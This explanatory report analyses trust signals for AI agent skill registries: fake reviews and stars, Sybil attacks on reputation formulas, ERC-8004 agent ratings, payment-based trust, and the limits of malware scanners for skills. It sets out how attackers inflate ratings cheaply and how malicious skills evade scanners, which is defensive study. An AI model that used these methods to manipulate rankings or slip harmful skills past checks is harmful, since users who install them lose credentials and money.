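People have been selling app ratings for years at low prices. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (Martens and Maalej, 2019) reports 43 providers of fake reviews identified in 2017. Of these, 34 sold reviews for money, and nine ran exchanges where developers reviewed each other's apps. A written review cost an average of $1.73 to $2.14 on Android and $3.41 to $4.24 on Apple's store. An Android rating without text cost $0.76 to $0.83, and an Android installation cost $0.33 to $0.40.

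At those prices, Newcomer could have overtaken Veteran for about $20. It needs 31 perfect ratings to pass 4.41, which is 26 more than it has, and 26 Android ratings would have cost about that much. A Bayesian average corrects for having too few ratings, but it can't do much about false ones. If the store raised C from 20 to 100, Newcomer would need 76 more ratings, at a cost of about $60, but an honest newcomer would have to earn the same 76.

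Stores try to raise the price of fake ratings by making each rating harder to produce. *FairPlay* (2017) notes that Google Play required reviewers to have a Google account, register a phone with it and install the app. Sellers of fake reviews adapted to such rules. Some of the exchanges that Martens and Maalej studied required reviewers to use a real device and keep the app for up to a week. One told reviewers to mix 3-star and 4-star ratings with 5-star ones, and to download other apps at random without reviewing them. These requirements made fake reviews slower and more expensive to produce, but also made them look more like real ones.

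Some developers get ratings by rewarding users inside the app instead of going to a seller. *Erasing Labor with Labor* (2022) examined Google Play apps that reward people for installing other apps, and found reviewers who admitted giving ratings in exchange for rewards. One wrote, "I rated it 5 stars to get credits".

Browser extensions also get fake reviews. *FakeX*, by Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues, analysed all 1.78 million reviews on the Chrome Web Store in February 2023. It looked for unusual timing, such as bursts of reviews within minutes, and for groups of accounts that kept reviewing the same extensions. It relied little on the text, because a vague "great extension" looks the same whether or not someone paid for it. The analysis found hundreds of review campaigns. The extensions with suspicious reviews included 86 malicious ones, with more than 64 million users in total.

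Many of the other extensions with fake reviews were not malicious, so a fake review is a reason to look more closely and no more than that. It's also hard for a store to judge reviewers by their history. Over 91% of reviewers had reviewed only one extension, so an account with a single review is normal, and an attacker who creates a fresh account for every review blends in. (One person posing as many is a Sybil attack, a problem with a large theory of its own.)

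The largest measurement concerns GitHub stars, which matter here because some skill directories copy them onto their listings. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) introduces StarScout, a tool that searches for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository and then does almost nothing else. The other is a group of accounts that star the same repositories at around the same time, which the researchers defined as at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, with each repository getting at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days.

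StarScout detected 6.0 million suspected fake stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Accounts that give fake stars sometimes also star popular projects as camouflage, without those projects asking for it. To exclude such projects, the researchers kept only repositories where suspected fakes numbered more than 50 and made up over half of the new stars in at least one month, and also made up over 10% of all stars. This left 18,617 repositories with suspected fake star campaigns. At the peak, in July 2024, these campaigns involved 16.66% of all repositories that gained 50 or more stars that month.

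These are suspected fakes, and the researchers had no access to private evidence such as internet addresses. They noted that even if the tool were 99% precise, it would wrongly flag about 180 repositories. Still, 90.42% of the flagged repositories had gone from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5.03% of a random sample. Many of the deleted ones had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were disguised malware, though they could not inspect the deleted files to confirm it.

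Fake stars were a poor way to build a lasting audience. A 1% rise in a repository's fake stars was associated with a 0.07% rise in real stars the following month, about a fifth of the increase associated with a 1% rise in real stars. The gain disappeared within two months, and after that a history of fake stars was associated with slightly fewer real ones. These correlations don't establish that fake stars caused the later decline, because careless maintainers might both buy stars and disappoint visitors.

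That should probably discourage start-ups hoping to win developers over. It matters less to malware authors, because about 84% of the repositories in these campaigns were active for less than ten days, and the penalty for faking comes long after the attacker has left.

### When ratings are still worth reading

Defenders of ratings can fairly reply that users care about more than safety. Most extensions are not malicious, and someone choosing between ten benign calendar skills mainly wants the one that works, which users can judge. If a skill books meetings in the wrong time zone, they will notice and complain, and a few hundred real ratings will then be a better guide to how well it works than any scanner.

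Community ratings work when users can see the fault, enough of them report it, and faking reports costs more than it earns. A large mobile store can meet all three conditions for a popular app. ClawHub mostly fails the second, since over three-quarters of its skills have no star or comment. It also has no negative star, so users can withhold a star but can't lower a skill's total if it puts their meetings in the wrong time zone.

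Similarly, a high download count might be indirect evidence that people have inspected a skill, because someone among its many users should have spotted any problem by now. This argument has some force for skills, because their instructions are plain text that anyone can read. But a download doesn't show that anyone read them, and the fake "clawhub" skill had thousands of downloads before a researcher noticed it.

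Xiong and Zhang tested the related idea that popular skills are more likely to stay on the registry. Skills that remained listed tended to have fewer downloads than those that disappeared in the March data, but more in the June data. When they adjusted for the age of each skill, the relationship reversed again. A skill can stay listed without being safe, and about 98% of skills stayed listed, so these results are weak evidence about danger. They do count against giving downloads a fixed weight in a trust score, because the right weight would have been positive in one month and negative in another. Xiong and Zhang also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming for it.

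Individual bad reviews are often more useful than the average rating. KrebsOnSecurity (2021), a security news site, investigated a counterfeit Microsoft Authenticator extension on the Chrome Web Store. The extension had only five reviews before Google removed it, and three of them were 1-star warnings. Users could spot this deception because they expected a Microsoft product and could tell they hadn't got one. The fake positive reviews were useful too, because the accounts that posted them led to dozens of other harmful extensions.

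A specific complaint, such as "this asked for my bank password", deserves attention even if the average rating is 4.8. It isn't proof, because competitors can buy bad reviews. Of the 11 review sellers who answered questions from Martens and Maalej, six offered negative reviews. Checking the complaint is still worthwhile, because it takes a user a few minutes and ignoring a real warning could do far more harm.

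ClawHub's skill pages used to display user comments, which Xiong and Zhang downloaded in March 2026. By their June collection, the pages showed only the number of comments, so users could no longer see whether any were warnings.

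## Sybil attacks on reputation systems and the defences against them

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. A crude attack might use a script to inflate a download count, while a more convincing one might involve fifty review accounts run by one seller. Computer scientists have studied the problem since the early days of file-sharing networks, and two of their results limit what any rating formula can achieve.

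### Telling one person from many

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network without a central authority has no practical way to stop one participant from presenting several identities. The proof holds even in a network where messages always arrive and nobody can forge anyone else's identity. A computer in such a network sees only identities, and it can check a new one only by testing it directly or by relying on identities it has already accepted.

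A direct test must require a task that one machine can't do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But if an old laptop can pass the test, an attacker with a hundred times the laptop's resources can pass it under a hundred names at once. The network must also test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise, one machine can pass, free up its resources and pass again under another name.

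Vouching has a similar weakness. If a network admits anyone whom ten members vouch for, an attacker with ten identities inside can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker with a single weak machine can get many identities admitted if honest members test identities at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten, and all 100 identities get in.

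This result need not apply to a registry with an operator, because the operator can act as the authority. But Douceur warned that many systems rely on an authority implicitly. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on whoever assigns the addresses, and a change in how they do so can undermine the network. ClawHub similarly relies on GitHub accounts, although one person can open several. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would also burden honest newcomers.

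### A graph that the attacker can copy

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. Symmetric functions score accounts using only the pattern of who rates whom, so a registry that can't tell who is behind each account can't rely on them to stop fake raters.

A reputation function takes a graph, in which each account is a point and each recommendation is an arrow, and gives every account a score. The function is symmetric if names make no difference. If someone relabels the accounts, each score simply moves with its account:

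F(π(G), π(x)) = F(G, x)

Here G is the graph, x is an account and π is any relabelling. Download counts, plain means and the Bayesian and beta scores from the previous section are all symmetric, as is PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by their links. A function is Sybil-proof for rankings if nobody can use extra accounts to catch up with someone who ranked above them.

To see why symmetric functions fail, suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each recommend Vera, who publishes a calendar skill, and nobody recommends Mal. Any useful function ranks Vera above Mal.

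1. Mal opens five accounts called Ann2, Ben2, Cara2, Vera2 and Mal2.
2. Ann2, Ben2 and Cara2 each recommend Vera2. The graph now has two identical halves with no arrows between them.
3. Imagine swapping every account's label with its copy's. The graph looks exactly as it did before the swap.
4. A symmetric function depends only on how the graph looks, so it must give Vera and Vera2 the same score.

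Mal ranked below Vera but now owns an account, Vera2, that ranks level with hers. Under most formulas, one more fake recommendation would put Vera2 ahead. The same attack works on a graph of any size and against any symmetric formula. Mal doesn't need to copy everything. Loiseau's lecture notes, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if the attacker may add only one account.

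A reputation function can resist Sybil attacks by treating some accounts differently from the start, though someone has to choose those accounts. If the score depends on Ann because the user already knows her, Mal can copy her recommendations but can't make Ann2 someone the user knows. Such a function is asymmetric, and Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof.

### What happened on ERC-8004

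ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on public blockchains, with no operator in charge. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and reached two cheaper chains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Anyone with a wallet can rate any agent that the wallet doesn't own or operate. The ratings cover agents and their services, so the figures can't be applied directly to installable packages such as skills, but they show what can happen when ratings are open to everyone and cost almost nothing.

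For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May 2026, the fees people paid to submit them, the files they linked to, and the payments agents received.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
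| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings without proof of interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers set four conditions that an average rating must meet before anyone can use it to decide whom to trust:

- Commensurability: the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
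- Robustness: a minority of dishonest ratings can't move the score wherever they like.
- Groundedness: each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Economic soundness: manipulating the score costs more than the manipulation can earn.

The registry met none of them. Reviewers can enter almost any number and explain it with a free-text tag, so the same field holds marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue in dollars. Even ratings with the same tag can use different scales. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the tag "review" marked agents out of 5 and others out of 100, so a rating of 5 out of 5 could lower an agent's average.

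Because a rating can be almost any number, one rating can also outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that mean to zero.

To test groundedness, Xiong and colleagues checked the file attached to each rating for a payment record or a link to a task. Hardly any files had either. A missing payment record doesn't make a rating false, because the standard doesn't require one and some services may be free. So they also checked the payment history of reviewers on Base, and found that only 6.2% had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there usually accept.

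On Base, the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments, some 259 times the cost of a rating. This ratio is only a rough guide to whether manipulation is profitable, because an attacker who changes an agent's score doesn't receive that agent's revenue. But each rating costs only about a quarter of a cent, so an attack needs to earn very little to cover its cost.

The Sybil figures come from tracing the cryptocurrency that every reviewer needs to pay fees. The researchers found the wallet that first funded each reviewer and grouped the reviewers whose funds led back to the same source. This method can group separate people together, since an employer or a cryptocurrency exchange might fund wallets for many of them, and it can miss a careful attacker, who could fund each fake account from a different source. The researchers reduced the first problem by excluding funding from smart contracts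 (programs that run on the blockchain), but an ordinary wallet can also fund many people. The 59.2% figure for BNB Smart Chain represents only 45 reviewers.

The behaviour of the flagged accounts makes coordination more plausible. In the largest groups, reviewers gave long lists of agents the same few scores with the same tags. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. Xiong and colleagues think this looks more like automated rating than independent opinion, which seems right, though automated rating isn't always self-promotion. They also found that, among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but raised the median BNB Smart Chain agent's by 9.

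Removing the flagged ratings left 77.9% of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no ratings to compare. On Ethereum, where rating costs more, the figure was 15.8%.

The designers of ERC-8004 never offered the plain average as a trust score. They warn about Sybils in the standard, require anyone who requests an average to specify which reviewers to include, and leave more sophisticated scoring to outside services. This division is reasonable, but users still need to know which reviewers to include, and the services meant to rate reviewers did not yet exist. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, noted that many operators protect their reputation systems by keeping the algorithms secret. An open registry on a public blockchain can't use this defence.

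### How many false ratings an attacker needs

The simplest fix is to cap each rating, say at 100, so that nobody can enter −155,000. An attacker can then raise an average only by adding many top ratings, and the number needed is easy to calculate.

Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and the attacker adds k ratings at the maximum, v. The new mean is:

(n × m + k × v) / (n + k)

The attacker wants this to reach a threshold t, where t lies between m and v. Multiplying both sides by (n + k) and collecting the terms in k gives k × (v − t) ≥ n × (t − m), so the attacker needs:

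k = n × (t − m) / (v − t), rounded up

Raising the average of ten ratings from 80 to 90 takes 10 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90) = 10 more ratings of 100. At median prices, those 10 ratings cost about $0.03 on Base and $0.55 on Ethereum.

The cost grows in proportion to the number of existing ratings. An agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 80 would need 1,000 false top ratings to reach 90, which would cost $2.70 on Base. A stricter threshold also makes the attack harder, since lifting the average of the original ten ratings to 95 takes 30 top ratings and lifting it to 99 takes 190. However, a threshold of 99 would also exclude most good agents. Few agents have enough ratings for either factor to matter. Among ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed only one top rating to reach 90.

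One recommended defence is to replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which would limit the effect of a single extreme rating. It would be less effective against many such ratings. If the ten original ratings are all 80, adding ten ratings of 100 raises both the mean and the median to 90. On Base, flagged accounts gave 92.6% of all ratings, so their ratings would have largely determined the median.

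Like an entry fee for accounts, a flat fee for each rating would put off most honest users if it were high enough to deter thieves. Xiong and colleagues suggest making the cost depend on influence. A reviewer could put down a deposit and lose it after a successful dispute, or a rating could count for more if the reviewer had paid the agent more. They also suggest limiting the combined influence of all reviewers who share a funder.

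### Starting from accounts the user trusts

EigenTrust, a method from the early 2000s designed for file-sharing networks, starts from a short list of participants whom the network's founders already trust. Each participant divides its trust among the others according to its experience with them. The algorithm then passes trust along these links again and again, and at each step it returns a fixed share, a, to the pre-trusted participants. It stops when the scores settle:

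trust in x = (1 − a) × (trust that others pass to x) + a × (x's share of the starting trust)

Suppose Ann is the only pre-trusted participant. She gives 90% of her trust to Vera and, by mistake, 10% to Mal. Vera trusts only Ann, while Mal and his Sybils trust only each other. If a is 0.2, the scores settle at 0.47 for Ann, 0.34 for Vera and 0.19 for Mal's whole group. If Mal adds a thousand more Sybils, the group will still share the same 0.19. Without Ann's mistake, the group's score would be zero.

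If a is only 0.05, Mal's group ends up with about half of all the trust, because trust that enters the group keeps circulating there and only a little returns to Ann at each step. A high value contains such groups but also keeps trust from travelling far, so honest participants several links from Ann get very low scores. *MeritRank* (2022) describes the same trade-off for a version of PageRank that starts from the user's own account, where the setting that limits Sybils also makes the scores less accurate.

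EigenTrust also depends on its founders choosing the right participants to trust from the start. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that this reliance on pre-trusted participants means the system isn't fully decentralised. Even an honest newcomer has a score of zero until someone who is already trusted deals with them and rates them well.

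Other methods look for the boundary between honest accounts and fake ones. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), SybilGuard and SybilRank assume that honest accounts have many links to each other and only a few to Sybils. That assumption would be risky on ClawHub, where most skills have no stars or comments, so honest users leave few links.

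Maximum flow calculates trust separately for each buyer, starting from the buyer's own contacts, instead of using a shared score. It treats trust like water in pipes. If the buyer trusts Ann up to $50 and Ann trusts Mal up to $10, at most $10 of trust can flow from the buyer to Mal. Mal can connect his Sybils to each other with pipes of any size, but all the water has to come through Ann's $10 pipe. In general, the flow can't exceed the total capacity of any cut, meaning a set of pipes that separates the buyer from Mal.

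According to Loiseau's notes, no set of extra accounts can raise an attacker's own maximum-flow score. An attacker can still climb the ranking, for instance by cutting off rivals whose trust flows through the attacker's account. Buyers face a more serious problem because each Sybil gets its own score. Stannat and colleagues show that an attacker can profit from having many Sybils even if none of them scores higher than the attacker. In the example, a hundred Sybils could each have a score of $10. A buyer who took them for separate sellers and risked $10 on each could lose $1,000.

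### Payments as evidence

Maximum flow needs some measure of trust between accounts, and ratings that cost a fraction of a cent are a poor one. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) uses payments instead. The researchers work at Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC. They collected data on 66 million payments made between 23 March and 26 August 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay automatically for online services. The payments came from 162,882 buyers and totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

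Anduin recommends services to a buyer by following past payments. If the buyer has paid a translation service, Anduin finds the service's other customers, whom the paper calls co-users, and sees what else they have paid for. Suppose the buyer has spent $4 on translation. One co-user has spent $8 on translation and $8 on a weather service, and another has spent $1 on each. The researchers tested three ways to score the weather service:

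- Plain maximum flow gives it 4, because the buyer's own $4 limits the total.
- A version that treats each co-user separately gives it 4 + 1 = 5.
- A version that lets co-users share each other's unused capacity gives it 8.

Mal can easily make his fake buyers pay his own weather service, because he gets back everything except the fees. But to count as co-users, they must also pay the honest translation service, and he can't recover that money. Under all three versions, his service's score provably can't exceed the amount he has spent at honest services that the buyer uses, no matter how many fake buyers he creates.

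They tested the scores on 813 buyers who later paid a service they had never used before. For each method, they checked how often the top-ranked service was the one the buyer chose next. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to get a new service to the top, or into the top 25, of all 813 lists.

| Ranking method | Next choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
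|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers overall | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Separate co-users | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Shared capacity | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Counting co-users predicted choices about as well as the shared-capacity version, but an attacker could take over the co-user rankings for a twenty-third of the price. Plain maximum flow was a poor guide because its strict limit left many services tied for first place. The shared-capacity version looks like the best compromise. To take over its rankings, an attacker would have to spend 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent in total.

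That protection is weaker for a single valuable target. An attacker would need to spend only $291 to reach first place for the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612. An attacker who expected to steal more than $291 would profit even though the proof holds.

The test also provides little evidence about safety, because it measured whether Anduin could predict the buyers' next choices, and a dishonest service that many people chose would have counted as a success. The 813 buyers are a small and unusually active group. Of the 136,646 buyers in the period used for the scores, only 3,656 paid for anything in the following month.

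Anduin's guarantee holds only if the attacker owns none of the services that the buyer already pays. The proof also assumes that no honest co-user has paid the attacker's service, on the grounds that such a payment would reflect genuine service. This is reasonable for translation, where customers can usually see what they got. It fails for credence goods, because honest customers who didn't notice a theft would keep paying and so raise the thief's score at no cost to the thief.

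A buyer with no payment history gets no recommendations, but one payment to an established service is enough to start receiving them. A new service is not recommended to a buyer until one of the buyer's co-users has paid for it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a curated list, which again means relying on whoever compiled it.

### Limiting what a buyer can lose

AgentValve takes on the problem of the hundred Sybils with $10 each. Instead of ranking sellers, it limits how much money honest buyers can have at risk with all of an attacker's accounts at once. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, describe how a payment works:

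1. The buyer's software finds one or more chains of trust leading to the seller, with enough unused capacity to cover the price.
2. A program on the blockchain checks the chains, makes the payment and reserves that much capacity on every link.
3. If the buyer reports good service, the program releases the capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, worth the price paid.
4. If the buyer reports bad service, the reserved capacity is gone for good. If the buyer doesn't report before a deadline, the program releases it without adding a new link.

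Step 2 stops Mal's Sybils from all using Ann's $10 at the same time, because a $10 payment to one of them uses up the full amount until the buyer reports back. In general, honest agents can't have more at risk than the total trust they have extended to the attacker's accounts. If two honest agents each trust an attacker up to $10, the limit is $20, whether the attacker has one account or ten thousand.

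Zhang and colleagues checked this by adding up to 10,000 Sybils to a graph built from real Ethereum transactions. The amount at risk stayed at the limit, but it grew in proportion to the number of Sybils under two simple policies based on total positive feedback. The test mainly confirms that the software does what the proof requires, since they chose both the attack and the comparison policies.

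The system starts from a set of accounts called TrustRoots, which must be honest. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee to get an initial link from one of them, and the link is worth exactly as much as the fee. With a $5 fee, buyers relying on that link can have up to $5 at risk with the seller at any one time. Most hobbyists could afford a fee that small. An honest seller can then earn more trust from satisfied customers.

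The system also refuses honest buyers' payments when it can't find enough trust. The Ethereum graph had 1,055 accounts and only 1,628 links between them. In a test of 100 payments, 44 had no set of chains that could cover the price, and even the most generous settings allowed only 50 to go through. Nearly all payments succeeded in a simulated market with 8,192 accounts and six links from each, so refusals might become rare if such a market grew. Processing a simple payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21, far more than the typical one-cent payment in Anduin's data.

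Attackers can also abuse complaints. A malicious buyer could pay honest sellers and then report bad service. This would destroy trust between honest accounts in the chain connecting buyer and seller. AgentValve limits the damage by capping the length of each chain. If the cap is ten links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most nine dollars of trust between them.

AgentValve limits losses at any one moment, but not the total over time. If buyers fail to notice a fraud before the deadline, the program releases the capacity and the seller can cheat again. Buyers who don't realize that a service is stealing from them may be happy with it and report good service, which raises the limit. The limit also covers only the money that buyers pay. Someone who installs a free calendar skill pays nothing, so the limit doesn't cover them, but they can still lose every password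 that the skill can read.

### Evidence of use for free extensions

Anduin has no payments to follow when skills are free, but a registry could instead ask the agents that use them for evidence. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes such a system for ranking agents. An agent that calls another would regularly send a signed summary of how many calls it made, how many succeeded and how well they went. The called agent could confirm the number of calls, and the marketplace would audit a random 1% to 5% of the records. New identities would start with little influence and gain more over time, much like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's game.

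The signatures would stop Mal from submitting reports in Ann's name, but his own agents could still report thousands of successful calls to each other. The proposal relies on audits and on spotting tight clusters of accounts to catch this, and its only tests of the ranking were simulations. Even honest reports would, like user ratings, miss a hidden theft, because the call would still count as a success.

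## Scanner verdicts and automated trust grades

Ratings and usage reports depend on someone noticing that an extension is harmful. A scanner examines the extension itself, so it can catch a theft that every user missed. Its verdict can be used alone or as part of a trust grade.

### How scanners work

Signature scanning checks an extension's files and links against known malware. VirusTotal, for example, collects verdicts from about seventy antivirus engines and from services that track dangerous web addresses (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*). A match is strong evidence of malware, but a new attack has no signature yet, and a harmful sentence in a SKILL.md file may never get one.

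Static rules search an extension for suspicious patterns without running it. The rules in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cover commands that run with administrator rights, scripts that download code and run it immediately, and code that reads environment variables, where programs often store keys. Static rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but legitimate extensions can also match them.

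Scanner rules written for code can check little in a skill that is only text. Rotifer, a project that makes a skill scanner, graded ClawHub's 50 most downloaded skills and found that 30 had no code files, 18 had code, and two were no longer available to download. It gave 39 A grades, so at least 21 went to skills with no code to check.

A language model can read a skill's instructions as well as its code and check whether the skill does what it claims to do. In March 2026, ClawHub (2026) labelled the skill Claw Secure Auditor suspicious for this kind of mismatch. The skill advertised VirusTotal checks and requested a key for them, but its code only searched local files for patterns and exempted itself from the search.

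Models give less consistent verdicts than rules. *Agent Skills in the Wild* ran its model three times on the same skills, and 94.5% of the verdicts were identical. Rewording the prompt reduced agreement to 91.0%.

The most resource-intensive method is to run the extension in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, builds each open-source server in a small virtual machine and watches for behaviour such as reading browser cookies or contacting an address that isn't in the server's code. It sends apparently malicious servers to internal review and displays less serious findings on the listing. If a server runs on its publisher's own computers, Glama can connect with a test account and inspect the replies, but it can't watch what those computers do with the data.

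Malicious skills have passed scanners, so a clean verdict is not proof of safety, and it covers only the version that the scanner examined.

### When scanners disagree

ClawHub passes the results of several scanners to a language model, which issues the final verdict. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three of those scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 skills at the end of May 2026. VirusTotal flagged 7.8% of the skills and static rules flagged 6.6%. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which mainly assesses how much power a skill gives the agent, flagged 48.7%.

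Over half the skills in the registry, 35,600 in total, were flagged by at least one of the three scanners. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner, and only 468 skills were flagged by all three.

Much of this disagreement comes from the scanners looking for different things. A skill called granola received SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100 because it uses the owner's existing login to copy meeting notes onto the computer. ClawHub's final verdict was clean because the skill discloses this. A "malicious" verdict can also mislead. ClawHub gave one to a web-browsing skill that promotes ways around bot detection, which is more of a threat to websites than to the person who installs it.

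Koc and colleagues argue that each scanner has its own specialism. As evidence, they note that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. The SkillSpector figure is weak evidence, because the dataset contains SkillSpector results for only 14 of the 206 skills, and SkillSpector flagged all of them.

A language model produced the final verdicts, which were 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. No human checked them, so the data can show how often scanners disagree but not which scanner was right.

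### Flagged skills and malicious skills

*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a Snyk scan of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, which found at least one critical problem in 534 of them (13.4%). The researchers then checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious (1.9% of the total), or about one for every seven skills with a critical problem.

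All 76 malicious skills had set off Snyk's detectors for malicious code and suspicious downloads. But the researchers looked for malware only among skills that the scan had flagged, so the result can't show how many malicious skills the scan missed.

Snyk's less severe warnings are an even worse measure of how many skills are malware. The scan flagged 17.7% of ClawHub skills for processing outside content, such as web pages, and 8.7% for direct access to money. A legitimate share-trading skill would almost certainly trigger both warnings. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say these warnings indicate exposure to risk, not malicious intent.

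*Agent Skills in the Wild* covered 31,132 skills collected from two community directories in December 2025 and reported that 26.1% had at least one "vulnerability". The paper uses that term for malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, and says its method can't reliably tell these apart. In a smaller sample sorted by purpose, the most common problem was failing to specify exact versions of the software a skill depends on, which is poor practice but not an attack.

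The paper also says that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". That description is too strong, because the patterns include reading login tokens and collecting keys from environment variables, and a rule can easily confuse these with a calendar skill reading its own key and sending it to the service. The later study, which covered the same two directories, confirmed 157 malicious skills. That is a rate of 0.16%, and 5.2% is more than 30 times higher.

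*Agent Skills in the Wild* checked its scanner against 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. The scanner flagged 60 skills, and the researchers agreed that 52 of them were vulnerable. Four of the eight false alarms were legitimate security tools, which need access to sensitive resources to work. The scanner was therefore fairly good at finding vulnerabilities as the paper defines them, but the test didn't measure how well it detects malicious skills.

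In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) re-examined skills that scanners had flagged. They collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they checked. They also compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, but all five flagged only 33.

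They then gave a language model a sample of cases that two scanners had both flagged, along with the surrounding GitHub project. A command that deletes files may look alarming by itself, for example, but make sense in a project that cleans up old backups. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but the remaining 0.52% is not a reliable estimate of the malicious share. Two researchers reviewed 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them benign. With so small a sample, that result would not be surprising even if 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious. The context check also left out ClawHub, where the largest known campaigns took place, because its skills have no GitHub project attached. A sound project is also weak evidence against malware that someone added to it with a stolen login, as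 in the campaign that ThreatRoundup described.

Scanners flag many more skills than are confirmed malicious, for several reasons. They mostly detect what a skill can do, but malice depends on the skill's purpose. Many surveys also count skills that are merely careless, and some real attacks don't leave the evidence needed to confirm them. Even a scanner that looked only for malice would raise mostly false alarms, because malicious skills are rare.

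### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

- There are 160 malicious skills. The scanner flags 144 and misses 16.
- There are 99,840 harmless skills. The scanner flags 4,992.
- Of the 5,136 alarms, 144 are correct, which is 2.8%.

In general:

share of alarms that are correct = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

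Here p is the share of skills that are malicious, r is the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and f is the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags.

A scanner alarm raises the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 36, which is enough to justify reading the skill carefully but not accusing its publisher. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 5,900, provided the scanner catches new attacks as reliably as old ones.

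To make alarms more trustworthy, a registry should usually reduce false alarms first. If the scanner caught every malicious skill but still wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, only 3.1% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless ones, 22% of its alarms would be correct.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends heavily on how many skills are malicious at the time. During ClawHavoc, when about 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, 71% of the same scanner's alarms would have been correct. A warning would then have been a good reason not to install a skill, while in a quiet month users could reasonably treat it as a prompt for a closer look.

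A registry that blocked every flagged skill at the 0.16% rate would remove about 35 harmless skills for each malicious one. ClawHub avoids some of these mistaken removals by blocking only the skills it labels malicious. When it introduced scanning, OpenClaw told publishers to expect some false positives.

### How scanners perform in tests

*MalSkillBench* tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Most of the malicious skills were ordinary ones into which a language model had written attacks, and the researchers kept those whose harmful behaviour they could confirm in a sandbox. They measured recall, the share of malicious skills that a scanner caught, and precision, the share of its alarms that were correct.

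Half the test skills were malicious, so precision was far higher than it would be on a typical registry. The last column below shows what precision would be, using the formula above, if 0.16% of skills were malicious.

| Scanner | Recall | Benign skills flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.16% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 80.5% | 0.7% |
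| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 71.4% | 0.4% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 84.6% | 0.9% |
| Cisco, static rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 78.5% | 0.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 93.2% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 26% |

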